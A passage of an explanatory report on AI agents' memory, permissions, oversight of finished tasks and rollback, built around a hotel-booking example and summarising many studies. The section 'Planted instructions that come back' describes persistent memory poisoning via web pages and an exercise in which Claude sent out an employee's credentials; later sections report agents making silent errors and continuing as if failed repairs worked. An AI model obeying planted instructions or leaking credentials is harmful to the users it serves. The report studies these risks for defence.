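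The benchmark's 118 requests are vague, such as "modify the meeting time", and the missing facts are in a history of 100 to 800 steps. GPT-5.5 completed 23.7% of the tasks without any history, 67.0% with a running summary and 73.7% with AppMem. AppMem's advantage over the summary came mostly from tasks with long histories, where GPT-5.5 completed 72.3% with AppMem and 57.5% with the summary. These results come from only one run per model. The tasks also have a correct answer in the history, such as which meeting the user created. A preference is harder to recover, because the history shows what the user chose once but not when they would choose it again.

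Other agents load their memory without searching it. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the design of programming agents to robots. Its system loads a file of preferences and lessons when a task starts, keeps it in context for every decision and updates it when the task ends. This avoids missing a relevant memory, but the model also has to process irrelevant ones at every step. *KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares complete logs with retrieved excerpts for three small models that operate phones. When the logs contained only relevant entries, using excerpts instead of complete logs raised one model's success rate from 13.6% to 20.4% but lowered another's from 15.6% to 13.7%.

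Assistants usually save memories without an explicit request from the user. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined 2,050 ChatGPT memories and found that users had explicitly requested only 4% of them. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found that users had explicitly requested 4.64% of 7,051 memories. The first study searched for words such as "remember" and "store", so it could have missed requests worded differently, but those probably don't account for most of the other 96%. Claude also saves things without being asked, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. The business traveller may therefore have made a passing remark about one trip without meaning to set a rule.

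### A preference from the wrong trip

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well phone agents use what they know about a person. It gave seven agents 130 requests with missing details, along with a history of 3,051 events. The agents could infer some of the details from the history, such as the user's usual restaurant, but had to ask for others, such as the time of tonight's dinner.

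Claude Opus 5 did best. It carried out 91.6% of the required operations but got every part of the task right only 47.7% of the time. It was correct on 76.3% of the choices it could infer from the history and 51.3% of those it had to ask about.

A few of the tasks resemble the family holiday, because the request contradicts an old habit or the user's recent behaviour has moved away from it. Agents made worse choices for the user in these tasks than in the benchmark as a whole, but showed no comparable drop in completing the operations. This leads to silent errors, such as a successful booking in the wrong area. There were only 21 such tasks, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The screen doesn't show that a preference is outdated, but it does show that an option is missing, and agents asked 2.3 times as many questions as usual when the user's preferred option was unavailable.

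Giving an agent more history can also make it ask fewer necessary questions. As Ning and colleagues gave one model, Qwen3.8-27B, more of the user's history, it asked fewer unnecessary questions, but the share of ask-only details it asked about also fell, from 33.6% to 21.2%.

The earlier rule for when to ask helps explain how this could happen. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the family doesn't want the centre. Asking is well worth it at the earlier costs. But if the saved preference leads the agent to estimate that chance at only 2%, it books without asking.

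*ColorAgent* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a phone agent that personalises its actions when it has a memory of the user and asks when it has none. Applied strictly, this rule would fail on the family holiday, because the agent has a memory and so wouldn't ask. It also needs to judge whether the memory fits this trip. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for the use of stored preferences, similarly notes that appropriate use depends on more than a shared topic. A search by topic would retrieve "near the centre" because it is about hotels. In tests of chatbots, *OP-Bench* (2026) found that adding memory made every model bring in personal details where they didn't belong. This is only indirect evidence about agents, since the chatbots weren't booking anything.

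### Making the old preference visible

Four features could expose the error before the family pays.

| Feature | What would happen on the family holiday | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded source | The user sees that "near the centre" came from a work trip in March | The user never opens the entry |
| Limited scope | The agent uses the preference only for work travel | The agent saved it as a general travel preference |
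| Expiry date | The preference has lapsed, so the agent asks again | The holiday comes a week after the work trip |
| Notice of use | "I'm searching near the centre, as on your work trip" | The notice appears only after payment |

Current products offer parts of this. ChatGPT can list sources below a reply, including past chats, saved memories and connected emails, although OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the list may not show everything that shaped the reply. If the agent were making a booking, a list that appeared with the final reply would come too late. Claude links to earlier chats when it searches them, but Anthropic's help page doesn't mention such links for saved memories.

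Both companies let users limit memory to a project, which is a folder of related chats. In Claude, a project also draws on the user's general memory by default. Claude could still apply the business preference in a traveller's "family holidays" project, unless the traveller switched off "Use account memory" for that project. ChatGPT's project-only memory blocks references in both directions between the project and the user's other chats.

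Controls for making memories expire are less developed. Anthropic deletes memories that haven't been updated for a set period, but only for organisations that have chosen a period. Neither help page describes a way for a private user to set an expiry date on a single preference.

Telling the user when the agent applies a remembered preference places little burden on them. Under the stated assumptions and the earlier figures for questions, such a notice is the least burdensome choice when the chance that the preference is wrong is between about 0.7% and 6%. Below that range the agent may as well apply the preference silently, and above it the agent should ask.

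### Permissions that outlast their purpose

A saved preference only influences the model, which may not follow it, whereas a standing permission changes what the surrounding software lets the agent do. If the user picks "always allow" for a booking site during a price comparison, the permission may still apply months later, when the agent tries to cancel a reservation there.

Standing permissions reduce approval fatigue, and they suit small actions such as renaming a file, but not payments. A permission for a whole site or application can cover both, so it would be safer to limit it to one kind of action or let it expire when the trip it was granted for is over.

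OpenAI offers "Always allow" for connected apps only on some personal accounts that the user has explicitly connected, and not for actions that need extra safety review. Desktop apps have a separate list, from which the user can remove access they no longer need. Claude in Chrome lets the user see which sites have permanent approval and revoke it.

If the user changes the approval mode in Claude's newer side panel, the change also applies to future sessions. Someone who relaxes the mode for one task therefore has to remember to change it back.

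### Histories and unfinished work

A history gives the agent facts to draw on and the user a record to inspect. OpenAI's Computer History lets ChatGPT and Codex refer to the user's recent activity across apps and websites (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI launches Computer History in ChatGPT for macOS*). It is off by default, and the user chooses which apps and sites to include. OpenAI advises pausing it during sensitive work or communications unless the other people involved have agreed.

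The agent's own mistakes can also enter its history. If the family keeps the room in the centre because cancelling is too much trouble, the history will contain two bookings in the centre. An agent that infers preferences from past bookings would become more confident in the wrong preference. AppMem's entries, for example, have no field for who made a choice or whether the user was happy with it.

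Saved state helps when a task stops halfway, perhaps because the traveller has to check the dates with their family. Claude in Chrome ties sessions to the user's account instead of one computer, so a session can continue on another computer. But the price or cancellation deadline may have changed by the time the task resumes. The agent should read both again before paying, and an approval for the old price shouldn't carry over to the new one.

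Mistakes in the saved state can also cause serious problems. An agent may never return to a pending booking that it recorded as finished, or may pay again for a paid booking that it recorded as unfinished. AppMem's merging rule has a related weakness. If the user leaves a search for a business hotel unfinished and later looks for a family hotel in the same app, the system merges the two searches into one entry. The model might keep the trips apart within that entry, but the rule doesn't require it to.

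### Planted instructions that come back

An attack through a web page can outlast the visit to that page if the agent saves the attacker's text. In its May 2026 account, Anthropic calls this persistent memory poisoning. The text might end up in the product's memory, a project instructions file, a folder the user has connected, or the saved state of a scheduled or long-running agent. The agent then reloads it every time it starts. A malicious hotel review could affect bookings on other sites months later, and deleting the sandbox after the first task wouldn't help if the memory is stored outside it.

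Ordinary workplace tools can preserve such text too. After the February exercise in which Claude sent out an employee's credentials, Anthropic's staff shared the successful prompt in their Slack chat. Someone then pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The staff added a distinctive string to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

Anthropic expects that software will increasingly need to check saved material for attacks at the start of each session. Recording the source of each memory would also help, because the system could then give text from a hotel's page less authority than the user's own words. Reading the memory list may not reveal an attack, since an entry that lists a certain booking site as the user's preference looks harmless even if the site's owner planted it.

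### The controls, and whether people use them

Since August 2026, Claude has used the same memory in chat and in Cowork tasks that run in the cloud, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Duet, the agent that works in the background, also uses this memory. A remark in a chat can therefore affect a booking the agent makes later. Cowork sessions on the user's own computer don't use this memory.

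| Control | Claude | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| View | A list of topics with everything saved | A summary that may leave out details |
| Edit | Change a topic, or tell Claude in a chat | Correct the summary or a saved memory, or tell ChatGPT |
| Delete | One topic, or everything at once | A saved memory, or the whole summary |
| Switch off | Pause memory and keep what is there, or reset it | Turn memory off; past chats remain |
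| Leave out of one conversation | Turn memory off before the first message | Start an unpersonalised temporary chat |

When the shared memory launched, users could not keep it on in chat and off in Cowork, as TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork* (2026) pointed out. They can now turn it off for a single Cowork task, but only before the task starts. A traveller who notices halfway through that the agent is using the old preference has to correct the agent or start the task over.

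Deleting a memory can take several steps. In both products, a saved memory can remain after the user deletes the chat it came from. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" makes the agent refer to something less often but leaves the source in place. To remove a saved memory completely, the user has to delete the memory, the original chat and any other source that contains it. In OpenAI's discontinued Atlas browser, deleting the browsing history also deleted the memories made from it, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* help page. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of commercial agents, calls whatever users can't directly delete "internal memory".

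These controls help only if people look at them. *What should AI forget?* (2026) reports that users often have an incomplete idea of what an AI system remembers and how it uses those memories. It adds that the usual controls leave users to notice bad entries and fix them one at a time. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) proposes that regulators stop developers from burying memory controls in a settings menu.

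People also differ in the control they want. In interviews about AI companions for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), one participant wanted the system to ask before using a memory, while another preferred to mark entries as outdated or wrong. Asking first would catch the hotel error without the user having to maintain the entries, but it would bring back many of the interruptions that memory is supposed to prevent.

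No study appears to have measured how often users open their memory lists, or whether an agent's memory makes users better or worse at catching its errors. The benchmarks measure whether the agent remembers and applies the right information, but they replace the user with a language model or a fixed set of rules. They can show that an agent would book in the wrong area, but not whether a real traveller would notice before paying.

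## Can users find and undo mistakes afterwards?

Checking finished work suits people who want to leave an agent running and come back later. When an agent books a family a room in the centre instead of near the beach, the family can still switch if someone notices before the free cancellation period ends. But people miss many mistakes in finished work, even in experiments that ask them to look, and an agent can take actions that nobody can undo.

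### What people miss in an ordinary trace

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues ran three studies for *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (February 2026). Each used traces from Magentic-UI and involved 12 employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. They could edit the plans, take over or try again, so a wrong result meant that the person and the agent had failed together. The table leaves out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults.

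| Task | Wrong results | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in the shopping cart | 1 of 9 | The log listed three added items, but the cart had only two |
| Save every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 5 of 10 | The agent usually did not scroll down to the appetizer section |
| Compare annual passes with day tickets for an aquarium | 10 of 12 | The agent often guessed the price of a child's ticket |

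The agent guessed the child's price in six of the aquarium attempts. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three found the right answer. The agent also assumed the family did not live in Washington State, whose residents pay less. Two participants noticed this, one because Magentic-UI asked and the other because they happened to be watching.

The long trace made such details hard to find. Many participants checked only the final answer, or opened the trace only if the answer looked odd. That habit is poor at catching silent errors, because a guessed ticket price looks like any other price. One participant noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway.

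Some results were hard to judge as right or wrong. Ticket prices varied by day, and the three people who noticed wanted different calculations, such as the average or the highest price. One of them also got only five of the six tuna recipes and considered that good enough.

Half of the participants liked the agent's clarifying questions and wanted more of them. Grouping the questions into one interruption makes sense because it would disrupt users less, but only two participants wanted this.

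### Three ways to summarise a finished task

In the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three kinds of summary by hand and asked 12 people, eight of them from the first study, to judge whether an agent's answers were correct. The first kind was a flowchart of the agent's main actions in order. The second, the cited summary, was a short text that described the answer and the process, with links to screenshots. The third listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, and then the assumptions the agent had made.

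| Summary | What it might show for the hotel | Wrong answers identified | Correct answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | Search, compare, book, save | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Cited text | "Booked a refundable room", with a link to the room page | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | "Refundable: yes. Assumed that 200 euros is the limit per night" | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

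The list of requirements and assumptions did best, but each design was tested on a different set of three tasks, so the errors in the list's tasks may have been easier to spot. The difference between 39% and 65% is also only six judgements out of 23. The list took the longest to review, and participants using it went back to the full trace more often because they had lost track of how the agent had reached its answer.

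Half of the participants praised the list of assumptions. One liked that it revealed other options, because an agent's citations otherwise lead the user down the path the agent took. Another liked that it showed what the agent could not find, which the other two summaries left out.

### Why a reasonable process misleads

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. It had visited the right site, opened the right page and taken its steps in a sensible order, so they assumed the result was right too.

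An agent's process often looks reasonable even when the task fails. Suppose 20% of an agent's answers are wrong, and its process looks reasonable for 95% of the correct answers and 85% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 76 are correct and look reasonable, and 17 are wrong and look reasonable. A user who sees a reasonable process should therefore still expect about an 18% chance that the answer is wrong, compared with 20% before looking.

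A fact that differs between right and wrong results is much more useful. Suppose the hotel's own email lists free cancellation for 98% of correct bookings and, because of a mix-up at the hotel, for 5% of wrong ones. Seeing free cancellation listed there lowers the chance of an error to just over 1%. A flowchart makes the process easy to judge but hides such facts, which may be why it did worst. Yet people also struggled when they couldn't see the process, because seeing it helped them notice skipped steps. One participant caught an error by noticing that the flowchart had no step for reading a particular review.

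### A faster check that caught no more errors

The third study combined the list with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if it was met, a yellow question mark if the agent had not found the information, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking one opened the relevant step and highlighted the evidence in the screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, half with this interface and half with the standard trace. Half of the agent's answers were wrong. Participants could use the web and had about five minutes per task.

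| Measure | Standard trace | New interface | Effect size (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when participants found a real error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence in wrong answers they accepted, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The effect size is the difference between the two averages, divided by how much individual results typically vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The intervals for accuracy and time both include zero, so the data are compatible with no effect, or even a worse result for the new interface. The interval for confidence only just excludes zero. The increase in false confidence could be tiny or very large, and a bigger study might not find it.

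The gain in accuracy amounts to two more correct judgements out of 48. Both came from right answers that participants no longer rejected. The new interface may have saved time, but the published averages imply that it did not help participants catch more wrong answers. They caught 13 of the 24 with either interface.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed to the false confidence. They had ticked by hand each requirement that the agent reported in its trace as met, even when the report was false. Automating the ticks might add more mistakes. Participants also tended to check what was easy to verify, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere.

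The most useful line for the hotel would probably be the assumption about what the 200 euros cover, since the user can quickly correct it. A tick beside "refundable" would be useful only if the software took the terms from the hotel's confirmation. Participants also wanted to change an assumption and have the agent continue from that point, which requires some way to undo what it has done since.

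### Silent errors in code

Programmers can check an agent's work more directly, by running the code. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well 36 programmers did this. Each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct solution, one that visibly failed the automatic checks, and one that passed them despite containing a silent error. The instructions had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

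Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors, or 39%. They missed the other 43, and in 34 of those cases (79%) they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were nearly as confident when they missed an error as when they fixed one.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants ran an example, questioned the agent or did some other check beyond the compulsory ones. But many of these checks could not have revealed the error. In one task, the code was supposed to add up a member's charges but ignored refunds. Running the example supplied with the task or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily expose this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

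Participants produced evidence that exposed the error in 35 tasks. In five of these they did not recognise what the evidence meant, and in another four they saw the error but failed to fix it. They fixed the error in the remaining 26, and in two other tasks where they found it another way.

Participants took longer on tasks where they fixed the silent error, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 minutes when they missed it. They also spent a larger share of that time not typing when they fixed the error, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Gaze and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish the two outcomes.

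Participants' sense of how thoroughly they had checked was more useful than their confidence. Sixteen participants caught one silent error and missed the other, and on average they said they had checked more thoroughly in the task where they caught the error. So feeling that you've checked a booking less carefully than usual is probably a better reason to look again than feeling unsure of the result.

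### The effects of a recent failure and of skill

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the difference as suggestive. If it holds up, people may be less likely to catch a reliable agent's mistakes, because those mistakes are far apart. At the 2% error rate in the earlier booking example, about 49 correct bookings would separate one mistake from the next.

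Participants with more programming skill fixed more of the silent errors, with beginners fixing 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact rates are uncertain. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Less skilled participants were not correspondingly less confident, so a user can be unable to judge an agent's work and still feel no doubt about it.

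Participants also improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after they saw how their first three solutions had done. More of their checks were relevant to the task, though they did not check more often. Some of the improvement may have come from suspicion of the experiment, since one participant began to expect a trap in the questions. People who use agents at home rarely get such feedback about the silent errors they miss.

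### From code to bookings

The programmers' main mistake was to treat passed checks as proof that everything worked, and a traveller can easily do the same. A "Booking confirmed" page shows that a booking exists, but not that the dates are right or the room is refundable. Asking the agent to "check the booking" may not reveal mistakes either, particularly if the agent still misunderstands the 200-euro limit. Similarly generic requests exposed few of the errors in code.

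The detection rates carry over less well. A hotel's total price is much easier to understand than a function that calculates refunds, and people may take more care with their own money. Different skills also matter. A frequent traveller may know that a site can show one price per night on the search page and another with taxes at the end, but someone who rarely books hotels may not.

On the other hand, a programmer can test code with invented cases, while a traveller can only test free cancellation by cancelling the room. The programmers also had reason to be suspicious, since a third of their tasks contained a silent error and another third failed openly. In daily use, errors are rarer and nobody asks for a verdict on each task, so people may well check less.

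The value of a check depends on how much of the loss the user can still avoid. Suppose, as before, that 2% of bookings are wrong and that a wrong booking costs 150 euros, or 5 euros in trouble if the user cancels in time. Reading a trace for nearly four minutes costs about 1.23 euros. If that catches 54% of errors, as in the third study, it saves an average of 1.57 euros per booking, so it is barely worthwhile. Reading the hotel's email for 90 seconds costs 0.50 euros and saves 2.32 euros if it catches four out of five errors. After the cancellation deadline, neither check saves anything.

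### Restoring files and reversing actions

A rollback returns files or a system to an earlier saved state. Backups keep copies in another place, version history keeps earlier versions of each file, and a snapshot records a whole folder or project at one moment. These help only if they were made before the mistake. *Parallax* (2026) therefore proposes software that automatically saves a file, setting or database entry before an agent changes or deletes it.

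Restoring a large snapshot can remove good work as well as mistakes. If the agent damages an itinerary on Monday and the user writes a packing list on Tuesday, restoring the whole folder to its state before the damage deletes the packing list. *EvoUndo* (2026) demonstrated this with changes to the software around an agent. In 300 tasks, a legitimate change followed one that had to be undone, and restoring the full snapshot never preserved the later change. The system can avoid this by saving only what an action will affect, but it has to know that in advance.

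Version history lets users find and undo mistakes in single files. In OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage service, the user picks an earlier version and restores it. According to Microsoft's *Restore a previous version of a file stored in OneDrive*, the replaced version stays in the list, so the user can reverse the restoration. William Baude's lecture notes were recovered through Dropbox's version history.

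Payments and messages are harder to undo because their effects are on someone else's computer. The user can only take a second action that makes up for the first, such as cancelling a room booking. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that rollback was the rarest capability it examined, and that reversing outside effects such as payments was even rarer.

| What the agent did | What the user needs to undo it | What may remain |
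|---|---|---|
| Overwrote an old itinerary | Version history | Later edits that the user has to redo |
| Deleted a folder with a command | A backup the agent could not reach | Changes since the last backup |
| Booked the wrong refundable room | Cancellation before the deadline | A wait for the refund; the right room may have sold out |
| Booked a non-refundable room | An exception from the hotel | Probably the loss of the full price |
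| Told the hotel the wrong arrival date | A second message | Anything the hotel did in the meantime |
| Sent passport details to a stranger | Nothing that works reliably | The stranger's copy |

Approval beforehand matters most for irreversible actions that affect outside systems. *Parallax* recommends human approval for these actions because its snapshots can't undo them.

Software could use differences in how easily actions can be undone to decide when to ask for approval. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts 536 agent tools into five levels of reversibility, with rules that also consider how the agent uses a tool. For example, saving a confirmation under a new name is easier to undo than saving it over an old one. In recorded runs, a guard based on these levels stopped the relevant action in all 29 successful attacks that the researchers could trace to a particular action.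 A simpler rule that distinguished only reading from writing stopped it in 18 of them. The guard added nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs.

The levels are less certain. One reviewer, working with AI help, approved ratings for 148 of the tools, and only 75 matched those Waghmare and Sufi had assigned. Their experiments with files, databases and browsers showed that recovery depends on what the system saved and what has changed since, so a fixed label can't guarantee that an action is reversible.

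### Which agents offer rollback

Programming agents have the most developed tools for undoing mistakes. Claude Code saves a checkpoint before each of the user's messages, and the user can restore the files, the conversation or both. It normally keeps the saved files for about 30 days. But according to Anthropic, it tracks only changes made with Claude's file-editing tools, so restoring a checkpoint can't reverse deletions made through the command line. It also skips linked files and most edits by subagents, the helper agents that Claude starts for parts of a task. The September deletion came from a script, so this feature would not have restored the project.

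Other programming agents differ in what they save and when. GitHub's Copilot CLI takes a snapshot of the workspace when the user enters a prompt, which the user can restore with an undo command. Cline's *Checkpoints* describes a snapshot after every file change or command, which should capture more of the changes a script makes inside the project. OpenAI's command-line version of Codex had no built-in undo in April 2026, according to *Error Recovery and Rollback Patterns for Codex CLI* (2026), a post on a personal blog. OpenAI had removed an experimental undo feature after it caused more problems than it solved, and may have added another since.

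Undoing an agent's changes can also damage or delete files. According to Anthropic, a rewind in older versions of Claude Code could follow links and change or delete files elsewhere on the disk. In the forum thread *Clicking undo after agent finishes work deletes the file*, a user of the programming tool Cursor reported losing a whole file after clicking undo, and a reply confirmed that this was a known issue. It's therefore sensible to copy the current files before restoring older ones.

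A few general-purpose agents also let users restore earlier versions of their work. Obvious, a workspace for documents and spreadsheets, saves a checkpoint of the whole project before its agent changes anything, according to Obvious' *Undo changes with checkpoints* (2026). Runable can return a conversation, its sandbox and all generated files to an earlier message. Neither description mentions reversing actions on other websites, so a hotel booking made by the agent would presumably remain after the rollback.

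It's less clear what Cowork offers. Syracuse University's guide for staff and students, *Claude Cowork*, warns that the agent can permanently delete files in any folder it can access. ITPro reported that when Cowork launched in January 2026, Anthropic urged users to keep separate backups of the files they gave it. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, Cowork sessions now run on Anthropic's servers but reach the user's files through the desktop app. Discarding a session would therefore probably not undo its changes to the travel folder. Keeping a copy of the folder in a backup service that Claude can't reach is safer.

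### Asking the agent to repair the damage

Without a rollback, the user can ask the agent to put things right. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can return a desktop to an earlier state. The researchers took successful runs that gave the same result every time, stopped each one partway through and led the desktop into an error. After the agent tried to recover, they replayed the remaining actions from the original run. The recovery counted only if the task then succeeded and the screen matched the earlier one. The replay matters because a screen can look right while a hidden setting is still wrong, just as a booking site can return to its front page while the unwanted room stays reserved.

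Agents rarely tried to go back on their own. EvoCUA-32B, an open model trained for computer use, recovered less than 1% of the time on average. Giving a model explicit instructions and a picture of the state to restore raised its success rate by about 18 percentage points on average, but even the strongest models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, often failed. Newer models may do better.

Failed repairs could make things worse. When recovery was part of the whole task, Claude's success rate rose from 70.3% to 71.8%, while EvoCUA's fell from 54.9% to 51.6%. Both changes are about as large as the variation between runs, so they may be due to chance. In some failures, the agent carried on as if the repair had worked, including one where it looked for a font in a menu that was no longer open.

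Some mistakes call for more than going back a few steps. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BackBench, a set of 50 tasks that begin after the harm has happened. In one, an agent has posted a file with sensitive employee information in a public chat channel. To repair this well, the agent should delete the message, check who still has access, send the file to the right channel and explain the error. Other tasks involve lost files, malicious programs or financial harm. The agent has either 15 or 50 steps and doesn't have to discover the problem, although the research on finished tasks suggests that discovering it is a large part of the difficulty.

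The researchers collected 1,130 comparisons between written recovery plans to learn what people consider a good repair. People generally preferred fast plans aimed at the immediate problem over thorough ones that also prevented it from happening again. The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write ten plans for each BackBench task and used a second model to choose one. In one version, the second model followed a written list of qualities people value, such as speed and few side effects, and in the other it had learned directly from the comparisons.

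Human judges compared the repairs in pairs, and from their choices Li and colleagues estimate that people would choose the version trained on comparisons over Claude alone 67% of the time, and the version with the written list over Claude alone 61% of the time. These figures don't show how often repairs succeeded, because a judge can prefer the better of two failed repairs. Some of the harm, such as a leak that people have already read, may be impossible to undo.

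People also disagreed about which plan was better. When two people rated the same pair of plans, their agreement was only a little above chance, at 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement. An agent that has booked the wrong room should therefore propose a repair and wait for approval. One traveller may want it to cancel immediately, before the deadline passes, while another may want to keep the room until the agent finds a replacement, because the family could otherwise have nowhere to stay.
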